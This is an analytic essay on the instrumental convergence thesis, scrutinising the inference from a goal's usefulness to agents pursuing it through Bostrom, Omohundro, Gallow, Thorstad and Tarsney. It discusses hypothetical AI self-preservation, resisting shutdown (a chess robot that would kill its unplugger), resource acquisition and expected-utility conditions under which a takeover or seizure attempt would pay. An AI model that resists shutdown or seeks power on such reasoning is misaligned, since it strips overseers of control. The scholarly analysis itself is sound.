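# Does the usefulness of a goal imply that agents will pursue it? The inference inside the instrumental convergence thesis

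## What are the two claims in the instrumental convergence thesis?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, and so would tend to pursue them. The idea matters most in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where it seems to offer a way to predict what a very capable machine would do even if nobody knows what its goals are. Its standard statement is in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom took the underlying idea from two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems would probably show certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He noted that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, yet filing one may be a fairly convergent goal for people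 in contemporary societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with much else that they want.

### Final goals and the agent that calculates pi

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. It might want electricity, computer chips and its own continued existence, but only as means to calculating more digits.

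Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could want something this pointless. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. How plausible this is depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom means something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which can serve any end. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

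The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. If Hume is right, no discovery would by itself give the pi calculator a new purpose. Even if he is wrong, the thesis would hold if an agent could have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. Bostrom also allows that a few combinations of intelligence and goals fail. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

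Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but deny that this is the kind of intelligence to worry about. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report their argument that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on and revise its goals, and that such a system would look for ethical coherence and might well give up an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. That seems a fair reply to the claim that danger requires reflection. It leaves open how often capable systems would reflect, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible.

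If an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, we can predict little about what it will do from its intelligence alone. Bostrom describes a few other ways to predict its actions. We might know what goal its designers successfully built in, or we might know that it is a copy of a human mind and has probably inherited human motives. If we know neither, we can ask what instrumental reasons would arise for a wide range of goals. Only this last approach works without knowing the goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's attempt to make it precise.

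### The formulation and the five candidates

In 2012, Bostrom claimed that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many kinds of situation, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains the same inference but ends with "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". "Situated" is presumably a reminder that agents always act in particular circumstances. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow treats the 2014 version as the official one in *Instrumental Divergence*.

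Bostrom's wording varies more within the 2012 paper than between the paper and the book. In the abstract, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents "will pursue similar intermediary goals", omitting the word "likely". Just before the formal statement, he writes that the goals are likely to attract "almost any intelligent agent", but in the statement itself he claims this only of "many" agents. The formal statement is the most cautious of these versions and the fairest to hold him to.

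He proposes five things as convergent, and for each he describes circumstances in which an agent would not want it, or more of it.

| Candidate | Why it would help | An exception that Bostrom allows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can still act for its goal | Software that can duplicate itself exactly need not value any particular copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are) | A future self with the same goal is more likely to work for it | Partners may refuse a bargain unless the agent verifiably adopts the goal of keeping its word |
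| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions | An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge |
| Technological perfection | Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values | Developing and learning to use a technology may cost more than it yields |
| Resource acquisition | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

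These exceptions differ in kind. Good advice makes extra knowledge less useful. Developing a technology may take so much that an agent does better not to, even though the technology itself is no less useful. What it takes to get something also matters in Bostrom's discussion of an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom supposes that the agent maximises expected utility, the value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. After making the paperclips, it could spend further resources on checking repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue, and would go on gathering resources to do so, as long as no other act had a higher expected utility. This depends on the agent giving up nothing relevant by continuing. Bostrom was therefore already considering what it takes to get a useful thing as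 well as the good it would do, though the formulation includes only the latter.

### Two claims joined by "implying"

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, splits the formulation at the word "implying". Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives each half a name:

- *Goal realisation.* Attaining certain things would raise the chances that an agent's final goal comes about, and this holds for a wide range of goals and situations.
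- *Goal pursuit.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things.

On his reading, Bostrom asserts goal realisation and also that it implies goal pursuit. Thorstad (2026) keeps both definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

The definition of goal pursuit does not by itself require agents to pursue the things that would help them. If every developer happened to build machines that wanted green tea, a wide range of agents would pursue green tea, but instrumental convergence would not be the reason. Bostrom rules this out with the word "these", and his abstract adds that agents pursue the shared goals "because they have instrumental reasons to do so". The two claims must therefore be about the same things, and the usefulness of those things must explain why agents pursue them.

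Thorstad credits the separation to Gallow and to his own 2023 writing, though Gallow draws it slightly differently. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. His "convergent instrumental value thesis" is that things such as power, technology and resources would probably be useful to Sia as means if she *had* them. This is close to goal realisation. He regards the instrumental convergence thesis proper as the claim that it will likely be instrumentally *rational* for Sia to pursue them.

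A goal can be rational to pursue without being pursued. Gallow connects the two by asking what we should expect Sia to do if she is ideally rational. Thorstad's goal pursuit claim has no such condition and is directly about what agents are likely to do. This difference is easy to miss. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, for example, adopts Gallow's division but states the second half as a claim about what superintelligent agents *will* pursue. The online entry *Instrumental convergence* stays closer to Gallow. It defines a kind of strategy as convergent if the best policies for most compactly describable goals are likely to fall within it. This definition is also about what would be best to do, and an agent can fail to do what is best.

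### Where the claims differ

Goal realisation is about goals taken one at a time. We ask, for each of many possible final goals, whether more computer hardware would help achieve it. Goal pursuit is about agents, and Thorstad stresses that an agent may have several goals and be unwilling to sacrifice the others for one of them. Goal pursuit also depends on which agents exist. Suppose that more hardware would help with 95 of 100 possible goals, but developers give nearly all their systems one of the other five. Goal realisation would then be true even though goal pursuit was false of almost every existing system. Bales and colleagues take this worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain the goals of future systems. Gallow calls fair, but sets aside, the related concern that an AI trained for some task is more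 likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing.

The claims also differ in that one concerns having a thing and the other concerns seeking it. Write *G* for the event that the agent's final goal comes about, and *X* for the event that the agent has some useful thing, say a second computer. For one goal in one situation, goal realisation is roughly the claim that

P(*G* | *X*) > P(*G* | not *X*),

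or in words, that the goal is likelier to come about with the second computer than without it. (Only roughly, because Bostrom means that the computer would bring the improvement about, and conditional probabilities can differ for other reasons.) Now write *S* for the event that the agent tries to get the computer. Goal pursuit, for this agent, is the claim that P(*S*) is high. But *S* does not appear in the inequality at all. The agent could have the computer without having tried to get it, if somebody donated one, and it could try for years and never succeed. Nor does the inequality contain any term for what the attempt would cost, which is where Gallow's objection to the inference begins.

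Finally, goal realisation is about what *would* help, while goal pursuit is about what agents *will* do. A pi calculator will not seek a second computer if it fails to notice that one would help, however many digits the second computer would add. Bostrom expects such oversights to become rarer as intelligence increases. A system also might not choose its actions by their effects on a goal. Thorstad observes that many arguments from goal realisation to goal pursuit rely on the assumption that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would, and that this assumption may not be obvious.

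John Danaher's early exposition, which the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) carried in 2014, uses an analogy that makes this last difference easy to overlook. Danaher compares convergent goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution. Eyesight is useful in nearly every environment, so lineages with very different histories have evolved it repeatedly. The comparison is helpful, but in evolution a known process connects usefulness with occurrence, because natural selection preserves what helps organisms survive and reproduce. Without selection, the usefulness of eyes would give no reason to expect them. The pi calculator also needs a process that connects a goal's usefulness with its pursuit, presumably its own reasoning about means and ends, and goal realisation does not include one.

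### Which claim a prediction needs

Bostrom wants the thesis for prediction. If there are convergent instrumental values, he writes, we may be able to predict some aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. He does not claim to foresee particular acts, since a superintelligence might find ways of pursuing these values that would never occur to us. But he does expect the pursuit. His warning about the pi calculator is that in many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself, and that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources. To get from there to an expectation that people will come to harm, one has to hold that the machine would act on the reason. Goal realisation does not supply that. (Goal pursuit may not be enough either, since it leaves open how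 far agents would go. Thorstad gives a separate name, "catastrophic goal pursuit", to the claim that they would go far enough to disempower humanity permanently.)

Gallow is especially wary of the phrase "will be incentivised". The claim that Sia will be incentivised to gain resources could mean either that resources would be valuable to her if she had them or that it would be rational for her to pursue them. People argue for the first, which is easier to establish, and then draw conclusions about her behaviour that require the second.

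Usefulness can be easy to establish, as in the case of power, which other writers have added to Bostrom's list. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without incurring costs, then power is useful to every agent by definition. Gallow notes that cost-free birthday candles are instrumentally valuable in the same sense, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them. If "power" means having more options, the claim that power is useful has some content but is no longer obviously true, because more options take longer to think through and having them may make others resentful.

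Several later authors nonetheless use the name "instrumental convergence" for goal realisation alone. Bales and colleagues define the thesis as the claim that certain subgoals are "useful for achieving a wide variety of final goals". They give the example of an AI that proves mathematical theorems and could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computing. They write that, given the thesis, "we might expect" advanced systems to pursue such subgoals, so this prediction is not part of the thesis itself. Thorstad finds the same pattern in Leonard Dung, and in Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who attribute their version to Bostrom although it covers only usefulness. This usage has some merit because it keeps the prediction as a separate step. But others use the name for the prediction. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, defines the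 thesis as the claim that we can expect a superintelligence to pursue various goals that are useful for most ends. A reader could consistently accept the thesis as Bales and colleagues define it and reject it as Southan and colleagues define it. Gallow comes close to this position. He finds the usefulness claim plausible for some of the items on the list and directs his criticism at the claim about pursuit.

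Danaher helpfully states the step explicitly. His "basic rule" is that if something is likely to increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goals, whatever they are and across a wide range of environments, then it is likely to be a subgoal of all agents. This is stronger than Bostrom's claim, which is only about "many" agents. But even a rule about "many" agents would be a substantive claim about how agents behave, and it could be false even if everything on Bostrom's list is as useful as he thinks.

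## What would make the first claim imply the second?

Bostrom defends the step from usefulness to pursuit in remarks before and after his formal statement. He argues that a goal's usefulness gives an agent a reason to pursue it, that the agent recognises this reason, and that recognising it leads the agent to act.

### Reason, recognition, action

Suppose a pi calculator still has most of its digits to compute. If it is running next year, it can compute more of them. According to Bostrom, this gives it an "instrumental reason" to try to be around in the future. The calculator might not notice this reason, but he thinks a more intelligent agent is, other things being equal, more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and so act in ways that serve its goals. He therefore expects predictions based on such reasons to work better for more intelligent agents, and he mainly discusses a hypothetical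 superintelligence.

Bostrom defends only the recognition step. He moves without comment from the claim that still running would help the pi calculator to the claim that it has a reason to *try* to keep running. He moves just as quickly from recognition to action. His definition of intelligence doesn't justify that step, because he defines intelligence as a skill, and an agent can have a skill without always using it. He also allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains.

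Most of his qualifications concern how strong the reasons are. An agent that does not care about survival for its own sake would still care about it instrumentally, but only "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". An agent may prefer to have less knowledge if it takes time to acquire or space to store. (His example from nature is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.) He goes further on technology. Handloom weavers may have had good reasons to oppose the mechanised loom, so he says technological perfection is widely convergent only in a special sense, with benefits and drawbacks judged by the agent's own final values. This makes it safer to infer that an agent will pursue technology, since it is more likely to seek technology whose benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But it also makes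 the prediction less informative, because we cannot tell which technologies those are without knowing what the agent values.

Bostrom's boldest claims are about a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals or opposition. Such an agent could begin to colonise much of the observable universe by launching a single probe that copies itself, so more resources would be worth having even if they added very little. He says that agents without this technology may often find it not cost-effective to invest in more resources. Even a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, discounts the future heavily, has a final value that forbids it, fears for its own internal stability, or has bound itself by a commitment. If an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that Bostrom says "we do not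 currently fully comprehend". He also doubts that we can foresee a superintelligence's particular acts, but he still expects it to pursue the convergent values.

His argument is strongest for a singleton, and there can be at most one singleton at a time. That case therefore cannot support a claim about many agents that exist together, though it can support one about many *possible* singletons, each with a different goal.

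### Omohundro's default

In Omohundro's earlier version, the step from usefulness to pursuit holds by default. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) describes drives as tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) goes a little further, saying that systems will *act upon* these tendencies unless something explicitly contradicts them. A tendency can be present and still be outweighed by a stronger one, as when a dieter declines cake, so its presence isn't enough for an agent to pursue the goal. A drafting note at the end of the online entry *Instrumental convergence* draws the same distinction, between "convergent pressure" and "convergent decision".

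Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that maximises expected utility will adopt the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro argues that if a roboticist keeps trying, the robot will want to kill the roboticist, because its utility function doesn't penalise murder. This last conclusion depends on the robot caring about nothing but chess.

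Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when turned off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is plausible, but it is a claim about what a chess-playing robot *should* do. To conclude that the robot *will* do it, we also need the premise that the robot does what it should.

Omohundro (2009) supplies that premise by definition. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in March 2008, he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Under this definition, showing that a means is the best one is nearly enough to show that the system will take it. But a machine could be very good at chess, translation and engineering without being intelligent in this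 sense.

Omohundro also argues that systems would come to fit the definition. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, wasting energy without ending up better off by its own preferences, and others could exploit it. Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro says that a system able to redesign itself would want to remove all its weaknesses, if this did not take too many resources, and would become more like the rational agent of economic theory.

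Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that the pressure toward coherence is so general. Someone with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but an agent that never bets, or expects to meet no clever bookmakers, loses little by being incoherent and saves some effort. The argument for this pressure also assumes a system that already has preferences and wants to satisfy them better, so even if it shows that such a system would become more consistent, it cannot show that a system without goals would acquire any.

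The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" is also ambiguous. If anything that stops a system from resisting shutdown counts as counteracting the drive, the claim can never be false, because every apparent exception would have had something counteracting it. If only deliberate design counts, as "explicitly" suggests, the claim would be false of a system that came out of training indifferent to its own survival although nobody had tried to make it so. Omohundro seems to intend this stronger version, because he concludes that developers must design systems carefully if they want them to behave well.

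### Three readings of "implying"

One claim strictly entails another if the first could not possibly be true while the second was false. Goal realisation does not strictly entail goal pursuit. Suppose that computer hardware, survival and the rest of Bostrom's list would help with nearly every possible goal, but no existing intelligent agent recognises this. Goal realisation would still be true, since it concerns what would help, but goal pursuit would be false, since no agent pursues these things. Bostrom can hardly have meant strict entailment, since he himself appeals to agents' recognition of what would help.

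It matters that the example covers all agents, because the thesis is only about what "many" agents are "likely" to do. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving her own mind or hoarding resources would only delay her. If she wants only to die, and has the opportunity, she has no reason to preserve herself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the other can take control. Cases like these would refute the claim that every intelligent agent pursues the things on the list but, as Gallow says himself, not the claim that many are likely to.

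On a weaker reading, "implying" means that goal realisation is evidence for goal pursuit. It surely is: if we learn that more hardware would help a pi calculator, we have more reason to expect it to look for hardware than if hardware were useless to it. But evidence can raise a probability without making it high. If the discovery raised the probability from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, it would be strong evidence, but we should still expect the pi calculator not to look for more hardware.

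Tarsney (2025) reaches a similarly modest conclusion about power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He formalises the idea in decision theory and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He adds that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Knowing that Sia prefers more power to less does not help us predict her choice between two options if neither gives her more power than the other.

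On the remaining reading, goal realisation entails goal pursuit when combined with background premises, some of which Bostrom leaves unstated. People often use "implies" this way, as when they say that a falling barometer implies rain, given what we know about the weather. This reading fits Bostrom's text best, since he states one of the premises. It is also the most useful reading, because working out *how strongly* goal realisation supports goal pursuit requires asking how probable the same premises are.

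### The missing premises

Take one agent and one useful thing, such as a second computer. The following would together guarantee that the agent tries to get it:

1. The agent has final goals and does whatever it judges will serve them best.
2. Its goals include one that the computer would serve.
3. Trying to get the computer would serve that goal better than anything else the agent could do.
4. No other aim of the agent's outweighs this one.
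5. The agent recognises all of this.

Goal realisation directly supports only the premise that the computer would serve one of the agent's goals, and it supports that premise only partly, because it specifies which goals a computer would serve but not which goals the agent has.

Proponents of the thesis sometimes point out that the premise about trying requires more than usefulness. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of getting to San Francisco by paying its author $20,000 for a plane ticket. That would help, compared with doing nothing, but somebody else will sell you a ticket for $400. To show that a strategy is convergent, he says, one must show that no other kind of strategy would serve most goals better. He thinks this is plausible for something as general as acquiring resources, but much less so for mining them with pickaxes. That seems right, although the general prediction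 also tells us less about what to look out for. Even when no better strategy exists, the risks and drawbacks of trying raise further problems.

Recognition is demanding, because a system will not automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more on better hardware. But the same entry describes how a system might come to pursue computing power without this understanding. If programmers give it more computing power and it then does better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour led to the increase. So the five premises are enough for pursuit, but they may not be necessary.

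In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner argues that instrumental convergence requires assumptions about how goals are distributed among AIs and how AIs turn goals into plans. By "psychology" he means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. He imagines standing in a long hallway with a room of apples at one end, a room of bananas at the other, and doors that open only one way. Whatever his psychology, the layout prevents him from eating both fruits in the few minutes he has, but which room he enters, or whether he stays in the hallway, depends on him. Similarly, the world may make safe plans harder to find or less likely to succeed, but whether an AI accepts a lower chance of success for the sake of safety depends on the AI.

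All five premises must also be true of the same agent. If each is true of 90 per cent of agents, about 59 per cent satisfy all five when the failures are independent, and only half do when no agent fails more than one. So even if each premise is usually true, many agents might not pursue the useful goal. Three of the premises need evidence about the agents themselves: that they act on goals at all, which goals they have, and that nothing else they care about outweighs the useful thing.

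### From possible goals to existing agents

A means might help with most possible goals but not with the goals that developers give most of their systems, as in the earlier example of computer hardware. Suppose that a means would help with 90 of 100 possible final goals, but that developers build 1,000 agents and give 950 of them goals from the other ten. The means would then help only 50 agents, or 5 per cent. Even if the other premises hold, the other 950 have no instrumental reason to seek the means, and reasoning more skilfully would only make this clearer to them.

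Nothing is odd about the agents in this example. The figure of 90 per cent comes from counting each goal once, and the figure of 5 per cent comes from counting each goal as many times as there are agents that have it. Let *h*(*g*) be 1 if the means would help with goal *g* and 0 if it would not, and let *p*(*g*) be the share of existing agents that have goal *g*. If each agent has one final goal, the share of agents with this reason to seek the means is

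Σ *p*(*g*) × *h*(*g*),

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Goal realisation is about *h*. To get the 90 per cent back, we would have to assume that the 90 goals which the means serves are, on average, as common among agents as the other ten. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis cannot justify this assumption, since a goal can be possible without any agent's having it.

Counting goals could also underestimate how many agents have a reason to seek a means. A means might help with only ten of the 100 goals, but developers might give 95 per cent of their systems one of those ten because customers will pay for such systems. Nearly every agent would then have a reason to seek it. So the gap between goals and agents does not in itself favour the sceptic, but it does make counting goals a poor substitute for finding out what people build.

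The same problem arises for situations. Goal realisation covers a wide range of situations, but agents might spend nearly all their time in the few where the means doesn't help. Gallow says he knows a natural way to spread probabilities over Sia's possible desires, but not over the decisions she might face.

The thesis could still be true if it only claims something about "many" agents. If developers built a million agents in the same proportions, 50,000 of them would have a reason to seek the means, and that would matter a good deal if one such agent could do great harm. But Bostrom also wants to make predictions about a single superintelligence, and anyone who predicted that each agent had this reason would be wrong 19 times in 20.

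*Instrumental convergence* largely accepts the point. It describes convergence as a property of the space of possible agents, not a prediction about any particular research lab. Its semiformal test takes every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language, keeps those that could work as tractable utility functions, and checks whether at least 90 per cent of them would favour the strategy. Both the threshold and the choice of language are arbitrary, and the entry admits this about the threshold. Since the number of bit strings doubles with each extra bit, more than 99.9 per cent of the strings in that range are over 990 bits long, before any filtering. No developer chooses goals in this way. In the entry's own example of the limitation, if you treasure a particular oak tree, you will not cut it down for wood, and it is "irrelevant" that most of the other utility functions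 you might have had would favour felling it.

He does connect the count to practice in one place. He says that building an agent that does not seek resources takes engineering effort, and that failures of that effort "will result in reversion-to-default". This is a further premise, and it is doubtful because a developer who aims at one goal and misses might produce something close to it, and goals close to a modest one may also be modest. The count does not show that a failed attempt would produce a typical goal from the whole space.

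A more direct defence appeals to ignorance. A page also called *Instrumental convergence*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that superintelligences built with current methods can end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. If we had no idea which of the 100 goals a system would have, we should be 90 per cent confident that the means would serve its goal. I think this is the best support for the step from goals to agents, though it supports a claim about our expectations more than one about a varied population. If every system were a copy of one model, for example, we should be 90 per cent confident that all of them have a reason to seek the means, and 10 per cent confident that none does. The argument also requires real ignorance, because evidence about what training tends to produce would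 change the figure.

How much such evidence should change it was the main point of disagreement in the comments on *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. The dispute was over a claim related to Bostrom's thesis, that most *plans* for achieving a very hard feat, such as inventing a fast emulation of a human brain, would also kill everyone. Turner objected that "most plans" means nothing until one says how an AI selects them. A commenter agreed in principle but compared the case to closing a sliding door between two containers of gas. Someone could track the particles and move the door so as to trap more than 55 per cent of them on one side. In practice nobody will, and the commenter thought the rarity of such lopsided arrangements was a good explanation of why the gas doesn't end up that way. The commenter left open whether AI is like this.

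The comparison works for gas because a person closing a door ignores where the particles are. Developers train their systems in response to what the systems do, so a count of possible goals should be weaker evidence than a count of gas particles. How much weaker depends on how well good behaviour in training distinguishes one final goal from another. A system that plays chess as its developers wish might want to win, to please them, or to keep running.

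## If having something would help, is it rational to try to get it?

Even if developers knew a system's final goal, and knew that more hardware would serve it, they could not yet conclude that the system should try to get it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might spend the time and fail anyway. He concludes that Bostrom's step from usefulness to pursuit is "not a good inference".

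In this example, Gallow knows that the money would be useful, and he does act on his goals. So his objection is different from the worry that an agent might fail to recognise its instrumental reasons, and appealing to greater intelligence does not obviously answer it. If he were more intelligent, he might see more ways of getting rich, but he would also be better at seeing which are not worth the trouble.

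His general claim is that whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would gain and give up by pursuing it, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how the agent's other options compare in these respects. To know whether Sia, his imagined superintelligence, will seek cognitive enhancement, we have to consider all of these factors, not just how much better off she would be if she had it.

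The example also illustrates the ambiguity Gallow finds in "will be incentivised". He has an incentive to become a billionaire in the sense that success would benefit him, but not in the sense that trying would be worthwhile. He calls the slide between the two senses a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a contentious claim by retreating to one that is easier to defend.

The billionaire example involves people, who want many things besides money, but its point also holds for an agent with a single goal. In the milk example, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Suppose that walking to the store and back takes her 20 minutes, that a delivery drone would take five, and that she would need a week to build the drone. If a drone were already by the door, she should use it, so having one would help. But building one would be foolish, because your milk would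 come a week late.

The answer changes if Sia's goal is to bring you a quart every morning for 30 years. The drone would then save 15 minutes on each of almost 11,000 trips, or more than 2,700 hours, in return for a week's work. Building it saves her time overall because she has more deliveries to make, while the drone and the time it takes to build are the same as before.

### When trying is rational

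The comparison is easy to state exactly for an agent that has one final goal, which it either achieves or does not, and that cares about nothing else. Such an agent maximises expected utility by making the goal as likely as possible. Suppose it is considering whether to try to get some useful thing, such as a second computer, and let

- *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds,
- *q* be the chance of the goal once the agent has the computer,
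- *f* be the chance of the goal after a failed attempt, and
- *b* be the chance of the goal under the best alternative to trying.

If the agent tries, its chance of achieving the goal is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Trying is rational when this is greater than *b*.

Suppose *q* is 0.9, *f* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5. The computer is then very useful, since the goal is much more likely with it than under the best alternative. But if the attempt to get it has only a 30 per cent chance of success, trying gives the agent a 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 chance of achieving the goal. That is less than 0.5, so the agent should not try. If the attempt has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of achieving the goal rises to 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69, and the agent should try. Trying is better than the alternative when the attempt's chance of success is above (*b* − *f*)/(*q* − *f*), which is about 0.43 here.

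These numbers are invented, but they show that the inference can fail for an agent with a single goal and no scruples. Making the computer more useful does not necessarily make it rational to try to get it. Even if having the computer guaranteed the goal, so that *q* was 1, an attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success would give the agent only a 0.44 chance of achieving the goal.

The inference can also fail when success is certain. The chance *q* must account for whatever the agent used up in getting the thing, whereas goal realisation concerns only the benefit of having it. If somebody gave Gallow a billion dollars tomorrow, he might have a 90 per cent chance of achieving his ends. If he had to work 30 years for the money, with little time left to use it, he might have a 40 per cent chance. If his present life gives him a 50 per cent chance, he should not try to earn the money, even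 if he were sure to succeed. This seems closest to what he has in mind, because he gives time as his main reason and mentions failure almost as an afterthought.

Usefulness is enough to make trying rational in one simple case. If failure would leave the agent at least as well off as its best alternative would have (*f* is at least *b*), and success would leave it better off, then any chance of success makes trying rational. Someone offered a free lottery ticket should take it, however bad the odds. Bostrom's step would therefore be valid, at least as far as rationality is concerned, if we added the premise that failure never leaves an agent worse off than its best alternative would have. Nobody believes this of attempts in general, and the question is how close a superintelligence might come to meeting this condition.

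Tarsney proves a more general result about an agent that can either take a weaker position or risk an outcome it likes less for a chance at a more powerful position. He counts a position as more powerful only if it lets the agent shift the probabilities of outcomes a little further in every direction than the weaker one does. Any expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will accept the risk *if it is small enough*. This is part of his answer to Gallow's complaint that power without drawbacks is useful only in the trivial way that birthday candles without drawbacks are. If an agent is sure to prefer the stronger position when it requires no sacrifice, it must also be willing to sacrifice something for it.

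That is a real concession to Bostrom, but how small a risk is "small enough" depends heavily on the agent's best alternative. In the example above, the agent would accept up to a 57 per cent risk of failure. If its best alternative gave it a chance of 0.85 instead of 0.5, it would accept only about 7 per cent. Tarsney also grants that real choices rarely, if ever, offer a position that is stronger in every direction, since most acts open some possibilities and close off others. He thinks the result is still useful as an idealisation, as theorems about free information are, even though information is hardly ever free.

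Two details of the condition support the view that agents will seek power. One is that whether an agent makes an attempt depends on its own estimate of *p*. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* requires that, from the AI's perspective, a takeover attempt have at least some realistic chance of success, and then assumes that this perspective is reasonably well calibrated. Without that assumption, an agent whose real chance was 30 per cent might believe it was 70 per cent and go ahead. The attempt would be a mistake, but it would still fit the claim of goal pursuit, which is about what agents do.

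The best alternative to seeking one useful thing may be to seek another. An agent calculating pi might decide against trying to get a second computer because it could more easily get the money to rent one. Trying to get the computer is then not its best option, but it is still acquiring resources. An objection to the pursuit of a *particular* means is therefore weaker against Bostrom's broad categories. It defeats the claim about resource acquisition as a whole only if the best alternative is something like continuing the calculation with what the agent already has.

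### Cheap probes and the 32 paperclips

Gallow reports that some people have defended the inference to him in conversation by saying that a superintelligence would have to give up much less than we do to get things. It might get with an hour's effort what would take a person a lifetime, so it would pursue many useful things that we sensibly leave alone.

Bostrom had already made a version of this argument about resources, using the self-copying probe that a superintelligence would have to build only once. He applies it even to a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use distant matter to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, or to build stronger defences around it.

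In terms of the condition, the probe makes *f* almost equal to *b*, because an agent that loses one probe loses hardly anything. Suppose the superintelligence has a 90 per cent chance of achieving its goal if it stays at home, 91 per cent if the probe succeeds, and 89.99 per cent if the probe fails. It should then launch the probe if it thinks the chance of success is more than about one per cent, because the possible gain is a hundred times the possible loss.

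Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light prevents its territory from growing exponentially. He argues that this agent would still have reason to keep expanding. Resources it obtains in the very distant future are worth almost nothing to it now, but so are the resources it would spend on a probe launched in 100 million years. The same discount applies to both, so if launching a probe is worthwhile today, it should be worthwhile then.

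This is right, but Bostrom adds that it holds only up to "a constant factor", and that factor could be large. An agent uses resources to build and launch the probe, and gets resources back later. If it discounts by five per cent a year, resources that arrive a century after launch count for less than one per cent of what they would be worth at launch, so an impatient agent might never launch the first probe. Bostrom's reply therefore shows that discounting gives an agent no reason to *stop* expanding later, but leaves open whether it would have reason to start.

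Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has even less to lose by trying. Once it has made the paperclips, it can use more resources to check them again. If it fails to get those resources, it is exactly where it was before, so *f* equals *b*, and any increase in its confidence is enough to make trying rational. Bostrom says this holds only if there is no relevant downside for the agent.

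The example is weaker than it looks, because the benefit is so small that a slight risk can outweigh it. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made 32 good paperclips, and another round of checks would raise this to 99.99 per cent. If it tries to seize the equipment for the checks and fails, there is an even chance that angry people will melt the paperclips down. It should then make the attempt only if it is more than about 99.8 per cent sure of success. An agent that has almost certainly achieved a modest goal has little to gain from such an attempt and a good deal to lose. Bostrom's argument still holds if the agent can get the equipment by asking for it.

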